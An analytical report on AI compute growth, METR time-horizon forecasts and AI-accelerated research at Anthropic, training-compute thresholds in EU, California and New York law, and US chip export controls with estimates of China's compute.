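Epoch AI estimated a speed-up factor of about 1.9, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smooth acceleration, which might fit the data equally well. It also found a 40% acceleration in the growth of METR's time horizon from October 2024.

No matching jump in training compute is visible. The compute of leading language models had grown about 5× a year since 2020, without a clear change in 2024. Individual models make the gap plainer. These are METR's original horizon measurements beside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute:

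| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 minutes |

GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4 and has a horizon 26 times as long. With ε at 0.45, the extra compute accounts for a factor of only 1.7. To explain the rest, algorithms would have had to improve about 12× a year, well above the central estimate of 3.5×. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 without reaching a longer horizon, and gpt-oss-120b easily beat GPT-4 with less than a quarter of its compute. Greenblatt (2025) similarly observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very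 large jumps.

Epoch AI notes that the break roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers an explanation in its *AI Futures Model* (2025): reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training, so developers could expand it very quickly without using much more compute in total.

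Suppose that a training run uses 100 units of compute, one of them for reinforcement learning. Multiplying that one unit by ten raises the total to 109. Doing so again raises it to 199, and a third time to 1,099. The first two expansions together roughly double the size of the run, but the third makes it more than five times as large. On this account, the 2024 speed-up should fade once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training compute. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected progress to start slowing at about that time.

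Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that three more leading models had continued the fast trend by April 2026. This may be because reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or because another cause had taken over.

Part of the apparent speed-up could come from the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, and the best models crossed that range in 2023 and 2024. This cannot explain the growth in 2025, which took place above that range. Between February and November, the time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 16 weeks.

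Fithian's result also weakens the assumption that ε is constant. If a tenfold lengthening of the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, the same increase in compute cannot multiply the horizon by the same factor at every starting point.

### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits the search for better algorithms. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. If AI agents can do researchers' work, the effective number of researchers can grow much faster than compute does.

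METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, and METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3× to 3× and a comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. Almost all of that period falls after the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

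METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7× speed-up caused by AI. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public part relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone can support a different reading, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

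#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve for overall progress to double. Effective compute grows through both training compute and algorithms. If each contributed one unit of growth before, the total was two, so doubling it gives four. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra's own range for this factor is 2 to 3.

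Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour × experiment compute, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so Cotra puts the present requirement at about 10×, though this could be far off in either direction. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12×. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

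#### Whether compute still sets the pace

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) distinguishes between compute limiting research now and limiting it later. On a strong view of bottlenecks, research can go no faster than its slowest-growing input. Compute growth did not accelerate at Anthropic, so a large increase in labour should have made little difference. A doubling of progress contradicts that view. But experiments could still become the limit later, once AI agents produce many more ideas than the chips can test. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale of training, and nobody could discover those until the compute for it existed.

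Whitfill and colleagues include a version of their model in which human labour contributes to algorithms alongside compute. With a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experiments, the equation becomes

g(Y) = 0.454 × [1.31 × g(R) + 0.64 × g(L)],

where L is the amount of research labour. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year, and on that basis halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of the full 50%.

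The same equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of AI labour. If research compute grows 3.3× a year and AI makes effective labour grow 10× a year rather than 1.6×, the horizon's growth rate would be about 1.6 times as high, close to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer. Halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter, so capability would still depend on compute, but much less than before.

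The calculation treats the growth of labour as given, but that growth would depend on how fast the AI improves. Davidson describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which helps produce better models. If the loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips, and the proportional rule fails completely. Davidson considers the METR assessment moderate evidence for that outcome but thinks either outcome is still possible.

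### The forecast and later measurements

The horizon has so far grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues used. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its suite and revised its estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) still gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

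The choice of trend changes the forecast by more than a year. Counting a month as 167 working hours, the horizon of Opus 4.5 has to double five times to reach one month:

| Doubling time | Date of a one-month horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 |
| 131 days | September 2027 |
| 89 days | February 2027 |

All three dates fall before or around the projected start of the slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth. If the recent pace continues, the slowdown would come too late to cause the delay to 2033.

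OpenAI's compute spending was still growing about 3× a year in 2026, much as the 2025 projections assumed, so there is no reason in that figure to forecast an earlier slowdown. But stalled revenue could make the spending projected for later years harder to finance, and how OpenAI divides its compute between research and inference may affect progress before changes in total compute do.

METR's tests can no longer measure the best models' time horizons precisely. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On the 196-day trend, the best horizon would have been under ten hours by then. The human data is also weakest for long tasks. When METR revised its test suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times, and the other times were estimates.

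*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential progress continued on work that a computer can check, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

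Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolated horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so performance on real work would lag benchmark performance by nearly two years even at a doubling time of 131 days. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, so the lag was widening.

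These findings are compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because agents can greatly speed up research by doing short, checkable parts of it. But they make the time horizon a poor guide to when AI could take over whole projects. A forecast that compute will produce a one-month horizon by some date only predicts performance on tidy software tasks.

### Compute assumptions in other forecasts

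People have predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing for decades. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. Moravec first said 2010 and later 2040, and Kurzweil said 2029. In 2020, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a system comparable to the brain and got a median date of 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A later model by Davidson gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, and updating the model moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

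Current forecasts differ in how long they expect fast growth in compute to last:

- Epoch AI's *AI 2030* expects the growth of training compute, inference compute and investment to continue to 2030.
- *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, argues that funding cannot sustain the pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Repeating this decade's increase in training compute would otherwise take until about 2050.
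- The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that compute would grow only 2.35× a year after 2028, half its earlier exponential rate.
- The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 projects slower growth than *AI 2027* did, for both the leading company's compute and its workforce.

The model of Whitfill and colleagues shows how much the LessWrong post's assumption matters. If spending stopped growing and computing power per dollar kept improving 30% a year, compute would grow 1.3× a year. If the horizon grew at the same rate as compute, it would double every 32 months instead of every 7. If the fleet grew 1.8× a year, as limits on power or money might allow after 2026, the horizon would double about every 14 months.

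In the AI Futures Project's model, though, compute explains little of the change in the forecasts. The December 2025 version put a "superhuman coder" about five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those years, and the need for compute to run experiments accounted for another. The assumed shape of the horizon trend mattered more. In Kokotajlo's version, each doubling of the horizon took less effort than the last, and switching to a steady exponential delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that people disagree strongly about this shape and that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

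The group has since moved its forecasts earlier. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved the median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because horizons had grown quickly and coding agents had become much more useful. In November, after METR's assessment, all of the group's forecasters expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. On that schedule, even a sharp slowdown in compute growth from 2028 would be too late to prevent the full automation of AI research, though it could still limit how fast the automated researchers make progress. But if the forecasters have mistaken gains on checkable tasks for progress towards whole research projects, much of the remaining progress will have to come in the years when compute is growing more slowly.

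## Laws that apply above a fixed amount of training compute

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers whose AI models took more than a fixed number of operations to train. These thresholds stay the same while training runs grow, so the laws cover more and more models.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Regulators want to know about a potentially dangerous model before its release, when nobody has yet measured what it can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the most suitable measure for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training starts from the planned model size and amount of training text. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. With the same algorithms, a developer also cannot reduce the compute without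 making the model less capable, whereas it might be able to lower the model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability.

Compute is also expensive, which keeps universities and small companies out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. At their price of $1.80 per H100-hour, and assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the costs are higher, at about $12.5 million and $125 million.

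More training compute usually makes a model more capable, and people can do more harm with a more capable model, but neither link is exact. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using a compute threshold only as a first filter. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs.

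### The rules in the EU, California and New York

| Rule | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | In force, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Signed September 29, 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked |

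Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

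The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. Since August, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model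 they release. Smaller developers that cross the compute threshold must publish only a high-level report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

New York has adopted nearly the same definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), the compute total again includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law also covers a developer that has begun training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so its duties can start before training is complete.

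President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to report to the government any planned or ongoing training above 10^26 operations, how they protected the finished model, and the results of their safety tests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the order as revoked, but California and New York use the same threshold.

### How fast a training run reaches the thresholds

In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s reach the European threshold in

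10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds,

or just under three days. The same calculation for three sizes of cluster gives:

| Cluster | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100s (used for Llama 3.1) | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1.1 million H100e (Colossus 2 in June 2026) | 6.3 hours | 2.6 days |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times.

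A developer needs only about 2,900 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the world's stock reaches 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, it could support about 17,000 such runs at once, although most of those chips would be in use for other work. The cost of a training run of a given size is also falling, and would halve in about two and a half years if computing power per dollar improved 30% a year.

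The thresholds were once close to the compute used to train the largest models. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the European threshold and half the American one. The largest estimate for a 2026 model is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 130 times the European threshold and 13 times the American one.

### How many models are above them

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and two had taken more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers would grow. The forecasts below are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, for all models released by the end of each year:

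| Training compute | April 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10^27 FLOP | None | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning projected that the total compute the world uses for AI would grow about 4.1× a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models in each size class received about ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size, so about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They assumed that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Finally, they simulated random models until the compute in each size class was used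 up, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

For each of several thresholds, the actual number of models above it from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90% intervals. This is a weak test, because Kumar and Manning fitted the trends to data from the same years. Their growth rate of 4.1× also looks high compared with the recent growth of the world's stock of AI chips. On the other hand, their database leaves out models that few people use or cite, so it undercounts models trained with much less compute than the largest.

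The number of models covered by European law may differ from the forecast. Some developers never offer their models in Europe, and the rules may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model could add to the total. Still, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the following months. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had described such models as the work of "a handful of companies".

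### Models that a compute count misjudges

Several recent models have been much more capable than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is below the American threshold, although it has a longer time horizon than Grok 4, which is well above the threshold. If the estimate is right, California's law would not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for GPT-5, but the company would still have duties as a developer if it had trained any other model above 10^26. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which easily beat GPT-4, is below even the European threshold.

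#### Small models taught by large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a large model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and generates 10 trillion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a small model with 70 billion parameters on that text takes six operations per parameter per token, or 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP is below the European threshold, even though the European count includes the generation of synthetic data. The small model also benefits from the large model's training, which may have taken a hundred times as much compute.

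As first signed, New York's law applied to distilled models whose compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the law would have just covered the student model in the example. The final version has no such clause, and a distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

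#### Longer reasoning at use

A developer can also get better answers from a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari finds that none of the compute thresholds in his survey applies to inference. He suggests that extra inference might let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP match one trained with 10^26, though this is an illustration he does not test. The gain surely varies between tasks.

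*The Closing Window* (2026) replies in part that if reaching dangerous capability took a great deal of inference, users might need large clusters, which the authorities could already be monitoring. But 10,000 times the compute of a typical chatbot reply is 10^18 operations, which a single H100 could do in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation. A large cluster would be necessary only if the task took far more compute than that, or if many people wanted to do it at once.

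Regulators can handle the problem through testing for models above the threshold, since evaluators can let a model reason for as long as a determined user would. The gap is therefore mainly with models below the threshold, which nobody has to test.

#### Reinforcement learning

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text. Later adjustments usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That advice is now outdated because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use have both become more important relative to pre-training. The rules in Europe, California and New York all count training after the initial run.

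The laws still leave open which model the compute belongs to. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model. It then uses reinforcement learning to turn three copies into specialists in mathematics, coding and science, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP each. Finally, it trains the base model on the specialists' best answers, which takes another 10^25 FLOP, and releases the result. Counting only the training of the released model gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the specialists' training gives 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold.

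*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's parameters, with specific exceptions. Lawyers could argue about whether the specialists contributed "directly". Erben and colleagues also point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a new version of an old one.

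### Raising the threshold

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without renegotiating the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review among the year's priorities. In April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

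If the European Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the number of models above it would take about two years to climb back to the same level. Kumar and Manning forecast that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, about as many as will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026. If the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, in 17 months it will exceed the new threshold by the same factor as it exceeds the old one today.

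Better algorithms are a reason to move the threshold in the other direction, because each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given capability. The two aims soon lead to very different numbers. Take a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, training runs that grow 5× a year, and algorithms that become 3.5× as efficient each year, a rate that is itself very uncertain. After three years:

- To stay equally close to the largest model, the threshold must rise to 10^25 × 5³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.
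- To cover the same level of capability, it must fall to 10^25 ÷ 3.5³ ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. The EU's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, which supports a higher threshold. California and New York define catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from one incident. A model that could help cause such a disaster does not become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation.

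However, lowering the threshold far enough to follow capability would be impractical. At least 54 models had passed 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, and the number has surely grown many times over since. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP for a different purpose, as a sign that a model that generates language is general-purpose at all, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

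California's law takes longer to revise than the EU's. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025), but the legislature has to pass them.

### A threshold relative to the largest model

Regulators could instead define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would check the largest existing model every three months and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together span 6 to 35. A stable number would let a regulator plan its staffing. It would also fit Erben and colleagues' recommendation that compute thresholds should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

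The largest training run used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, so a rule setting the threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would put it at 1.3 × 10^26, close to the figure in the American state laws. The two would soon diverge. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, in line with one forecast, the relative threshold would rise to 2 × 10^27, and competitors' new models the size of today's largest would be exempt regardless of their capabilities.

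The rule would also require a reliable figure for the largest training run. Leading developers rarely publish one, so regulators would have to collect the figures confidentially. Developers would need to know the threshold before starting a long run, so it would make sense to fix it at the start of training rather than at release.

### Revenue tests and rules for whole companies

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Before the law took effect, an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

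Revenue is easy to check and shows which companies can afford to comply. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has many customers. Under both state laws, such a company would not have the main duties of a large developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

Rules that apply to whole companies avoid some of the difficulty of assigning compute to individual models. California's framework for managing risk covers the whole company, so a large developer that has trained one frontier model cannot escape the duty by assigning later reinforcement learning to a different model. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, will also forbid large frontier developers from developing or operating frontier models in New York without a current disclosure statement, which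 they must renew every two years.

Both states still use the compute of a single model to decide which companies are frontier developers. A company that only distils other developers' models could stay outside both laws indefinitely. A test based on yearly spending on research compute would cover more of these companies. A threshold of $100 million, for example, would cover OpenAI and the much smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, and nobody would have to divide the compute among models. It would probably also cover some companies whose research poses little danger.

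### Whether compute should remain the first filter

The case for keeping compute thresholds is that every alternative comes too late or is harder to measure. A regulator cannot count a model's users before its release or test its capabilities before it is trained. Capability tests have also become less informative for the best models, as METR found with its time horizon. Other laws also use crude numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society, without presuming that every large platform is dangerous.

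Critics reply that compute thresholds no longer select the right models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds shortsighted. Ansari would keep the thresholds to identify potentially powerful models, but add rules for how companies run those models.

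Growth in compute mostly causes a fixed training-compute threshold to cover harmless models. This is fairly easy to correct if the developer only has to notify the regulator, run tests and show that its model is safe. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning cause the threshold to miss dangerous models, and raising it makes this problem worse.

European law can correct both problems, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. California and New York include 10^26 operations in their definition of a frontier model, so their laws don't cover a model below that figure, however capable it is. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter therefore supports the European design much better than the American one. Adding a power to designate models below the threshold would improve the state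 laws more than changing the threshold would.

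## Export controls and the division of compute between countries

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China. Unlike compute thresholds, export controls are meant to keep some developers from getting the chips at all. To judge the controls' effect, analysts need to know how much compute each country has, but companies do not report their chips by country.

### Estimating national shares from customs records

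In October 2026 Melito and Juniewicz released the AI Chip Imports explorer, an Epoch AI database that combines customs records with data on domestic production. They found that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In principle, the sum for each country is

compute that stays = imports − re-exports + domestic production kept at home.

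Adding up the AI systems that companies have disclosed gives a similar American share, almost three-quarters in May 2025, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. But economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) warn that the Chinese figures in such counts are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

Customs records also have weaknesses, because they describe goods crossing a border and a chip may cross several borders before it is used. It can leave Taiwan as a chip, go into a server in Mexico and enter the US as part of a computer. The resulting figures can look odd. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), for example, South Korea, one of the world's largest chip makers, imports more semiconductors from the US than it exports there.

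Transit countries cause the largest discrepancies. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who relies on the Malaysian records will count $3.2 billion of servers in the wrong country. If those servers all held H100s, at about $35,000 per chip including its share of the server, they would contain roughly 90,000 chips. This is less than 0.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but it could be 5 to 10% of China's.

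Some shipments of AI servers do not appear as computers in any country's records. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million of servers with AI chips that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Customs records also don't show who uses a chip. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. Those chips count towards Malaysia's and Thailand's totals. Epoch AI's separate estimates of smuggling also exclude them, because they cover only hardware that physically enters China. If Chinese companies rented a quarter of the 18% of compute outside the US and China, they would have access to 14 or 15% of the world total rather than 10%.

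Epoch AI's table of chip owners, which relies largely on company accounts, puts Chinese companies' share of the stock at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also own chips abroad, so their share should, if anything, be higher than the share located in China. The two figures cover different periods, but a twofold difference suggests that neither is precise.

### Measuring Huawei's site at Horinger

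Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used high-resolution satellite images to estimate the IT power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one of its three zones because it had very few cooling towers and so was unlikely to hold AI chips. The other two had four apparently finished buildings, and the size and number of their cooling units implied 286 megawatts of IT power. Only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use, which lowers the estimate to about 217 megawatts.

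Satellite images showed signs of operation at three of the four buildings, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the IT power of those three at 170 megawatts. One image showed vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when blades move while the satellite is taking the picture.

Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so the site has about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

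Horinger's compute is about 7% of the 1.1 million H100e that Colossus 2 had in June 2026, and 5.5% of Colossus 2's 1.475 million at the end of November. The fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e in late December, and a fifth should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One was Wuhu, which Epoch AI now puts at 53,000 H100e. A one-gigawatt site built by the Chinese developer Z.ai may be an exception. Z.ai has reportedly finished the site and partly switched it on, using only Chinese chips (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). Filling a gigawatt of IT power with Horinger's mix of chips would take about 630,000 910Cs, or 70% of all those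 Huawei had sold by March 2026. Unless the site uses other chips, most of it is probably still empty.

China lags the US less in data-centre buildings and electricity than in AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the US. The US has about 2.3 times as much data-centre power as China, but about seven times as much AI compute.

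### The rules from October 2022 to now

American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, that is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The first US rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip with both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023 the US government removed the link-speed condition, which stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. The government added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

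In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although its TPP is more than three times the original limit. Sellers must show that the exports will not reduce the supply available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Epoch AI reported that in April 2026 official Nvidia exports to China were still paused, though the company was preparing to ship H200s.

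Renting was legal throughout because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

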